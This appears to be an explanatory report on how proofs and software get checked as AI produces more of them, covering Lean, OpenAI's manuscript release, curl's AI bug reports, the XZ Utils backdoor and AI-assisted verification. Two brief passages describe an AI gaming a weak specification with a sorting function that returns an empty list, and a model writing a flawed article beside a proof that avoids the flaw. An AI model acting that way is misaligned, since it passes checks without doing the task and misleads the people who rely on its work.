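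The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, gave the proof to 12 referees, who did far more than referees usually do. After four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to try. They had found no step that looked wrong, but parts of the proof were too big for people to read. The journal published the paper in 2005.

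Hales was not satisfied with 99 per cent certainty. In 2003 he started a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. He and 21 colleagues finished in August 2014. One large batch of inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time to verify. They found mistakes in the original text, but none were fatal. A sceptic now has to trust only the checking program and the formal statement of the conjecture, which is short, rather than Hales and the 12 referees.

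### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Multiply together the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*, counting each once, and call the product *r*. Usually *r* is much bigger than *c*: for 4 + 11 = 15 the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so *r* is 330. Occasionally it is smaller, as in 5 + 27 = 32, where *r* is only 30. The conjecture states that for any ε above zero, however small, there are only finitely many cases in which

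*c* > *r*^(1+ε).

With ε = 0.1, the second example is no longer an exception, because 30^1.1 is about 42.

In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted four papers, totaling about 500 pages, that he said proved the abc conjecture. He had developed the underlying theory largely alone over many years, and few other mathematicians could follow it. In 2018 two German specialists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto and concluded that Corollary 3.12 of the third paper had a gap that no small repair would fix. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating some objects as identical when the theory keeps them distinct. A journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but had recused himself from handling them.

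Outsiders have little way to judge this dispute. Most of the people who say they understand the proof learned the theory from Mochizuki or his close colleagues, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement adds less than their number suggests. Scholze is among the most admired mathematicians alive, but if Mochizuki is right, Scholze misread the theory, and only someone who has mastered it could tell. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, an essay on Terence Tao's blog, gives Mochizuki the benefit of the doubt for the sake of argument and still thinks the papers have failed, on the view that even a valid proof adds little to mathematics if its author cannot get it across to anyone else.

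A machine-checked version could settle the dispute, because the abc conjecture is short and easy to state. People have started a project to formalise Mochizuki's proof. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit's page *Some Notes on AI* mentions the project and the concerns of Kirti Joshi, a mathematician who has worked on the same theory. If the project succeeds, nobody will need to choose between Scholze and Mochizuki. If it stalls at Corollary 3.12, that will support Scholze and Stix but won't prove them right, since a proof may be hard to formalise just because its author explained it badly.

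### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its users have built a large shared library, Mathlib, of definitions and theorems that new proofs can use. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean it could look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
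    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

1. Everything before the word "by" is the formal statement. The symbol ∃ means "there is". So *m* and *n* are natural numbers, *m* is twice some number *a*, *n* is twice some number *b*, and the theorem is that *m* + *n* is twice some number *c*.
2. The last three lines are the proof. They take out *a* and *b*, offer *a* + *b* as the number *c*, and leave the arithmetic, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), to a routine called omega.
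3. Lean turns those commands into a complete list of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one against a few basic rules of logic. If the author had offered *a* + 2*b* instead, the check would have failed.

Nobody has to trust omega or the author, because the kernel rejects any bad step, including one caused by a bug in omega. An AI can therefore write the proof by any method, even one that nobody understands. The kernel is small enough for a programmer to read, and other people have written independent versions, so a doubter can check the same proof with several programs.

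In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof, and reported that finding them cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's public prices. Mathematicians have also used Lean on older results. Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) mentions hearing in early September that Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalized in Lean.

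### What still needs an expert

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement is the one in the paper's title. Suppose a problem concerns sequences of integers that decrease for ever, such as 5, 2, −1, −4 and so on, and someone types "natural numbers" instead of "integers". No sequence of natural numbers can decrease for ever, because it cannot go below zero. Since no such sequences exist, Lean will accept a proof that they all have any given property, including one that the integer sequences lack.

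An expert can catch a mismatch between a formal statement and the intended claim by reading the statement and the definitions it uses. How long that takes depends on the definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only addition, powers and the natural numbers, so almost anyone can read it. A theorem in modern geometry may depend on dozens of definitions that only specialists can judge.

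noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, on a company blog, lists two easier checks. Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, but an author can declare more, and so assume what the proof was meant to show. One command prints every axiom that a theorem uses. An author can also leave a gap with the word "sorry", which lets everything built on top of it go through. Someone has to look for these things, but that person need not be a mathematician.

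A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Alexander Bastounis and colleagues warn in *Navier–Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that a model can write an article with a flawed argument and a separate formal proof that avoids the flaw. Readers who want to reuse the method will look in the article, so they could pick up the flawed argument.

Experts must also say which results matter. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that this can also happen with no outside force, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* A proof checker can accept both results, but someone who knows the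 subject has to explain that they answer different questions and how much each one tells us about real fluids.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

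A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told the site that he suspects people will find more errors.

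The 17 corrections affected 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, but they cover only what came to light in a day. A better guide is the share of manuscripts that a program has checked. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 per cent came with Lean code. People have to read the remaining 400 or so.

Screening matters more when a company tries thousands of problems at once. Suppose the model had written a convincing but wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, and OpenAI's screening had let through one in 100 of them. About 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. The real share may be much lower. Nobody outside the company knows how often the model produced wrong proofs or how well the screening worked. Results checked in Lean avoid this problem,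 provided the theorems are stated correctly there.

In late September, Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, predicted that the results in OpenAI's collection would prove true, because "the lean translations can and will be checked" (Goldberg 2026, *Mathematics and AI*). That reason does not apply to the manuscripts without Lean code. She was less sure that the manuscripts would contain proofs that people could learn from. Asaf Karagila, a set theorist, was unimpressed by OpenAI's paper on a problem in his own field, and wrote that he had not read its Lean proof and did not intend to (Karagila 2026, *Blog posts from 2026*). Some readers thought this disqualified his criticism, but he was not disputing that the theorem is true, and a mathematician can accept a theorem and still find the paper useless.

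OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes rules for revising and citing the papers, and credits recommendations from an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In September, OpenAI had acknowledged in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace of the results surprised its own mathematicians. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians advising the company called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". If two referees each spent a working week on each of the 722 manuscripts, the job would take about 58,000 hours, or some 32 years of full-time work for one person.

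### Proofs faster than people can absorb them

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, writing it up clearly, getting other mathematicians to accept and use it, and working it into textbooks. When proofs were rare, mathematicians could judge progress by counting solved problems, because the later stages usually followed. Tao warns that proofs will now accumulate faster than people can check them, that checked proofs will accumulate faster than people can write them up readably, and that even good papers will overwhelm volunteer referees.

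A public database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-written proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has offered to check a substantial number of them, and some submitters admit they are not qualified to judge. The organisers of First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research problems, had to recruit experts for the same reason. In the second round, experts refereed four AI systems' answers to ten problems. Seven problems received at least one passing answer, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. Nobody had officially graded the first-round answers, and Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, could say only that AI had solved between six and eight of the ten problems.

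Better checking programs help only with the second stage. Cohn, a mathematician who works on sphere packing, calls much AI mathematics "slop". It may be correct and contain new ideas, but it is full of unnecessary calculation, and mathematicians get little credit for the slow, unpleasant work of going through it. Programmers use "technical debt" for the future work created by code that works but hasn't been tidied up, and Cohn's title applies the phrase to proofs. Tao also worries about proofs that are too polished. Human authors tend to slow down at the hard step, with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to pay attention, but a model may write that step as smoothly as the easy ones.

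Tao thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a program has verified the proof. This would protect referees' time and keep people in charge of mathematics. But it would also delay true and useful theorems whenever the few people able to give the talk were busy, even for engineers who need only the answer. A simpler rule would let people publish a verified theorem at once but require them to label it as unexplained.

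AI companies have little reason to do the slow work of cleaning up their models' proofs. Terence Tao told a podcast in late November that they treat these proofs as "toxic waste", a by-product of training that they release after minimal cleaning (Faisal, 2026, *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*). He would rather see large teams of people and AI systems work on mathematics together.

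### Claims that need a laboratory

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can hold everything needed to check a proof. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, points out that a proof needs no real-world data or experiments. The same is true of some problems outside pure proof. DeBardeleben describes one in which the goal is to find the largest network where no node has more than a given number of links and any node can reach any other within a given number of steps. A program can test a proposed network in moments, whoever or whatever designed it. Between January and early October 2026, people replaced 192 records on the public list, covering 80 of its 126 cases.

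If a paper claims that a drug shrinks tumours in mice, a program can rerun the statistics and look for impossible numbers, as Carlisle did by hand. It cannot find out whether the mice existed, whether someone mislabelled the cages, or whether the tumours would shrink again. As DeBardeleben points out, a model has no access to a measurement that nobody made. An AI reviewer can sometimes find a flaw that people missed. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes one such flaw in a cryptography paper, but it was a mismatch between a definition and a construction that both appeared in the paper.

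Repeating an experiment is slow and expensive. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. In 2021, after eight years, it reported on 50 experiments from 23 of the papers. None of the original papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking the authors for more detail, and many authors did not help. Where the team could compare the size of an effect, the repeated effect was typically 85 per cent smaller than the original. A smaller effect doesn't prove that the first team was wrong, because cell lines and laboratory conditions differ, and the repeat can contain mistakes too. Someone who knows the technique has to decide which result to believe, and often needs a third experiment to do so.

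## Checking software

Software should be easier to check than an experiment on mice because anyone with a copy of a program can run it again, but each run shows only what the program did that time. To rely on a program, people need to know that it does what it should, and nothing else, for every input it may receive.

### What each kind of check misses

Most careful projects have a second programmer read every change before it goes in. This reader can in principle catch any problem, including working code that should not be there, but in practice readers miss a lot. In 2013 Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit). On average, each developer found between two and three. Nobody found all seven, and about one in five found none.

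Testers run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They can't try everything. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take about 585 years to run them all. Random tests work well against faults that affect many inputs. If a fault affects one input in a million, the chance that ten million random tests all miss it is

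(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 22,000.

If a programmer has hidden a function that runs only when the program receives one secret 64-bit number, ten million tests have less than one chance in a trillion of finding it.

Automated scanners take over some of this work. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of scrambled inputs and watches for crashes. It needs a signal that a run went wrong, which programmers call an oracle, and many serious faults give none. For example, a banking program that shows one customer another customer's statement doesn't crash. In a logic bug like this one, software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs and reports that the simplest methods worked best.

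A formal proof covers every input at once, but only for the properties that someone wrote down.

### How few people read widely used code

In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. One volunteer had written the faulty code, one other person had reviewed it, and servers had been running it for two years. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time.

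curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish programmer who founded the project, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg 2026). In a talk, Stenberg (2026) named the seven members of its security team. More than 200 people had contributed code in 2026 by late November, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, but only fourteen of them had made ten or more changes.

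### The XZ Utils backdoor

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in nearly every version of Linux, unpaid and more or less alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful small fixes. In 2022 several other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to let someone else take over. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was a hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

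In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor. It let whoever held a secret key run commands on a server through SSH, the program that administrators use to log in remotely. SSH doesn't normally use XZ, but Debian and Fedora, two popular versions of Linux, had modified SSH to load another component, which loaded XZ.

Jia Tan had evaded each kind of check. He hid the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data. The script that extracted it was in the packages that Linux distributors download, but not in the public source code that people read. Tests could not trigger the backdoor without the secret key. In 2023 Jia Tan had also persuaded Google's free fuzzing service to switch off a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Another change contained a stray full stop that disabled a security sandbox.

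Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian. He noticed that failed SSH logins were using too much processor time and that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Freund could take the code apart because it was open to anyone, which counts in favour of open-source software, but he would have had no reason to look if the backdoor had run a little faster.

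Jia Tan had a good track record, the evidence Goldman valued most, but had apparently spent two years building it in order to plant the backdoor. The accounts that pressed Collin to share control were probably run by the same person or group, so their agreement should have counted for nothing, but Collin had no easy way to know that. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

### Bug reports at curl

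From 2019 the curl project paid people who reported vulnerabilities, spending more than $100,000 on 87 confirmed ones. Then language models made it easy to write a convincing report without understanding the code. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg 2026), a set of slides for a talk, dissects one that named a function that didn't exist and quoted a debugging session that never happened. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. By mid-2025 about one report in five was AI-generated junk, and only about one in 20 described a real vulnerability.

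Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He ended the rewards at the start of February 2026.

After curl went back to its old reporting service in March, the reports were mostly accurate, although nearly all showed signs of AI help. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) summarises Stenberg's account of the change.

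| Period | Reports, compared with 2024 | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | More than 15% |
| 2025 | About 2 times | Less than 5% |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times | About 15–16% |

The team now had to confirm and fix about 70 real vulnerabilities for every 15 in 2024. It can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but an accurate report takes hours to days of work, according to Stenberg's slides. In May he wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his colleagues. Exhaustion had also made Collin ready to accept help from a stranger.

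In late October, when curl was receiving about ten reports a day, it began requiring reporters to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly so that more people could help assess them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can read the posts too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw. He had considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body will register it. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg 2026), he rejects the advice to ignore AI reports, because they point to real flaws.

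AI scanners are now better at finding faults than at judging whether they matter. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl a list of 45 reported security vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no real security risk, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have put the vulnerability it warned about into correct code. So 41 of the findings described real faults, but someone who knew how people use curl still had to go through all 45. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026, the service had just sent 25 more, which the team put off until after its next release.

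### How developers review AI-written code

AI also writes a growing share of the code. Tests alone are a poor guide to whether a project should accept that code. In early 2026 the research group METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

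Reviewing AI-generated code well takes time. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Three-quarters said they read every line of it. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools, though METR has since said that newer tools probably do save time.

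Less careful developers seem to be common. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers that the software company Sonar published in January 2026, 96 per cent didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it. These answers were self-reported, so the true figure for checking may be lower. In 2025 Miku Watanabe and colleagues studied 567 changes that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Projects accepted 84 per cent of them, 55 per cent of those without alteration. Some reviewers will have read the code and found nothing to change, but a reviewer who didn't read it would have left the same record.

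Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, their reviews took 91 per cent longer, and they had 9 per cent more bugs per developer. The company's 2026 report found that the number of changes merged without review rose by 31 per cent as AI use grew. These are correlations from a company with a product to sell. The bug count includes only defects that somebody noticed, and nobody has a good measure of how many reviewers miss.

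Some contributors may not understand what they submit. In *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026, Stenberg complains about people who paste in long AI-generated explanations instead of discussing their changes, and suspects they can't explain the changes. curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes, whether or not they use AI.

### More findings than people can confirm

Anthropic publishes counts from its own search of open-source software for vulnerabilities. The figures on its dashboard, Anthropic (2026), run to 2 November.

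| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic says human review limits the pace of the work. About 28,000 findings had not yet reached a reviewer or a maintainer. At the past year's average rate, the six firms would need more than four years to review them. Patching is slower still. The dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches in late May, and over the next five months Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day while maintainers patched about three.

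The firms confirmed 94 per cent of what they reviewed, while curl accepted 11 per cent of its batch. The two rates measure different things, because the dashboard counts a finding as valid even if it duplicates another or the maintainer is unlikely ever to fix it. Outside reviewers have also lowered some of the models' severity ratings. In an early update on the project, Anthropic reported that 1,752 findings its model rated high or critical had been reviewed. Of these, 90.6 per cent were real, but only 62.4 per cent were confirmed as high or critical.

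In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the project's early figures, complaining that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Anthropic's dashboard now lists a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later confirm that it didn't rewrite the finding. But they can't tell from a hash whether an unpublished finding is real. Delays in reporting also waste the reviewers' work. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 18 findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

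After a maintainer confirms a vulnerability, other people need to know how serious it is and which products contain it. Many companies get this from the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST, whose analysts add these details to the public register of known vulnerabilities. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut back this work, and within three months its analysts had left more than nine in ten new entries untouched. It promised to clear the backlog by that autumn but did not. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000 entries, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyse every entry and began giving priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, and to those in critical software or software the federal government uses. Users of other products have to rely on the maker's rating or pay someone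 else for an analysis.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof that a program has no faults of a certain kind would save people from looking for them one by one, but such proofs used to take too much work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. The proof for its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025) uses these figures in *Prediction* to explain why few companies had tried anything similar.

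Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

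1. The team started from 239 existing fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to a library and watch for trouble.
2. They turned each test into a theorem: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
3. Claude wrote a proof, after fixing the library where it found a bug.
4. Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, verified every step.

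A fuzzer might try billions of inputs, while the proofs cover every possible input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. According to OpenNET's report on the project (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

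The comparison with seL4 makes the new project look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code can do only what its specification allows, which is close to showing that it does what it should and nothing else. The 123 libraries have proofs only that certain test programs don't crash, in a mathematical model of one type of chip running one thread at a time. A library could pass while giving wrong answers, or while containing a backdoor like the one in XZ, since a well-made backdoor doesn't cause a crash.

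Other results suggest that AI reduces the work needed for fuller proofs too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. In February Theorem reported translating all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another with about two person-days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. Nobody has yet repeated the seL4 proof this way, so the labor saved on a proof of that depth is unknown.

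### A sorting function that loses the list

A specification can also be too weak to establish what its readers think it does. Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and someone writes the specification "every number in the result is at least as large as the one before it". In Lean, a function that throws the whole list away satisfies it:

```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

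theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

A function that always returns an empty list can be proved to return a sorted list, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Lean accepts the proof, so an AI that had to produce a verified sorting function could offer this one. Obvious fixes to the specification don't help much.

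| Specification | Bad function that satisfies it | Its result for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result is in order | Return nothing | An empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | Return zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, no new numbers | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| In order, each number as often as in the input | None | 1, 2, 3 |

The last specification fully determines the result for a list of numbers, but not for a list of customers sorted by surname, because two people called Smith could come out in either order. It also doesn't limit how long the function takes, or stop a program that uses the function from sending the list to someone else.

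A careful programmer could catch the mistakes in this example, but even specialists miss mistakes in longer specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited a set of 161 programming problems, with specifications in Lean, that researchers use to test whether AI can write verified code. They found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, all of which the people who built the set had accepted. AI agents did much of the auditing, and some of the errors could be disputed, but even 40 faulty specifications would be a poor result for a set that experts wrote and checked.

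The software that a proof relies on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with a Lean proof. The runs revealed no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did reveal two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in the runtime, the shared software that every Lean program depends on.

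### Whether proof needs fewer experts

AI reduces the need for people who can write proofs. According to the website of Dafny (2025), a language for verified programs, guiding its automatic prover takes a knowledge of logic that most developers have never been taught. Kleppmann expects AI to supply that knowledge. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, because a checker will reject an invalid proof. But he thinks someone with expertise must still write and read the specification.

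Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point from experience. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells this kind of work and so has reason to stress how hard it is, but the errors that Sosso and colleagues found suggest that they are right. They also welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, because trying to state exactly what code should do exposes where it fails to do it.

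The number of specialists still needed depends on the property being proved. "The program never crashes" means the same thing for a music player and an XML reader, so a few experts can check one specification and one model of the chip for thousands of projects. Fewer experts are then needed, but each matters more, because a mistake in the shared model could undermine all 239 proofs. Rules about which hospital staff may open which patient's record differ from hospital to hospital, so someone who knows the hospital has to state the rule and someone who knows logic has to confirm that the formal version matches. For properties like this, proof moves the experts' work to specifications and may require more kinds of expert than code review did.

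AI can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that studied three existing codebases, decided what to prove, and produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems with almost no human work. The system found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. But the drone's operator would still need someone who understands drones to read the theorems and check whether an important one is missing.

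In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read, discuss and reuse. Proof checkers have removed most of that objection, since they can verify a proof without anyone reading it. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) revisits the argument and points out that people don't fully understand the programs that AI agents write. A proof can partly make up for this, but when the requirements change, someone has to understand the code or trust an AI to change it.

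Buyers cannot tell from the phrase "formally verified" how much has been proved. It may describe a program with a proof as thorough as seL4's or one proved only not to crash on small inputs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but says the phrase does not make him confident that a system is correct. A supplier could help by publishing the specification alongside the proof, in plain language as well as in code, so that a customer's own engineers can see which guarantees it leaves out.

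## AI systems as checkers

An AI checker is an AI system that judges evidence, code or claims, including the output of other AI systems. People increasingly use AI checkers for material that a proof checker can't judge, such as mammograms, ordinary mathematical arguments and papers about mice. An AI checker's verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct, so its value depends on how often it is wrong and whether anyone notices.

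People and AI checkers can divide the work in several ways.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screens, a person decides | Every item | A shorter list for the expert | Nobody looks again at good items the AI removed |
| A person and an AI both judge | The same item | Two verdicts and a rule for disagreements | The person follows the AI, or both make the same mistake |
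| AI judges alone, experts audit a sample | Every item, with a few also going to experts | A verdict on everything and an estimated error rate | A rare but serious error falls outside the sample |
| Two AI systems argue before a judge | A question and two opposing answers | One verdict, from a person or a model | The more persuasive side is wrong, or neither side sees the flaw |

### Screening mathematical solutions

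A model can write hundreds of attempts at a hard problem, nearly all of them wrong, that only a handful of people are able to judge. A screen that passes bad attempts wastes those people's time, and one that rejects a good attempt may lose a discovery. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe a screen called OSVERIFY in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. The user sets the share of valid solutions it may reject, and it tries to reject as many invalid ones as it can within that limit.

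1. A language model divides the solution into parts, and those into smaller parts. It searches each part for possible errors, with the whole solution in view.
2. The model then examines each proposed error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The program repeats this 16 times for each error.
3. The solution's score is the highest number of "serious" votes that any one error received.
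4. If the score reaches a set threshold, the program rejects the solution. An expert reads the rest.

The design assumes that a model can judge a specific accusation more easily than a whole proof. Asking for more opinions on the whole proof didn't help much on competition problems, where going from 16 opinions to 64 left the share of invalid solutions caught at about 40 per cent.

The team tested OSVERIFY on mathematical solutions already known to be valid or invalid. They used an older, weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate checking problems beyond the model's ability, and gave it neither reference answers nor a proof checker. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when allowed to reject at most 5 per cent of the valid ones. "Voting" means asking the model 16 times to judge the whole solution.

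| Test set | Valid | Invalid | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 50 | 58 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify, also competition-level | 37 | 163 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof, research-level | 35 | 59 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to research problems and 20 are valid. Without screening, experts read 50 solutions for each valid one they find. At the research-level rates in the table, one valid solution would be lost, and experts would still have to read about 34 difficult proofs for each valid one with voting, or 23 with OSVERIFY.

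The table overstates the system's performance, because the team set each threshold using the same solutions on which it measured the results. In a fairer test, the team set the threshold with 100 other valid competition solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of the 50 valid ones, while voting under the same rule rejected none of the invalid ones. The research-level set is too small to support firm conclusions. It has 35 valid solutions, so a 5 per cent limit allows one wrong rejection, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate of about 13 per cent.

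Nie and colleagues also used stronger commercial models to review 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in every one. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held after correction. OSVERIFY also caught an error in a number theory paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed. These cases show that OSVERIFY can find errors worth an expert's time, but not how many false alarms experts also had to read.

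### How Swedish researchers tested an AI reader

Medicine has tested AI checkers far more thoroughly than mathematics or peer review has. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Swedish researchers compared this with a cheaper arrangement in which software marks suspicious areas and gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that score 10, and one reads the rest.

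*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening with AI support found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard double reading. Both groups had a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent with AI support, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

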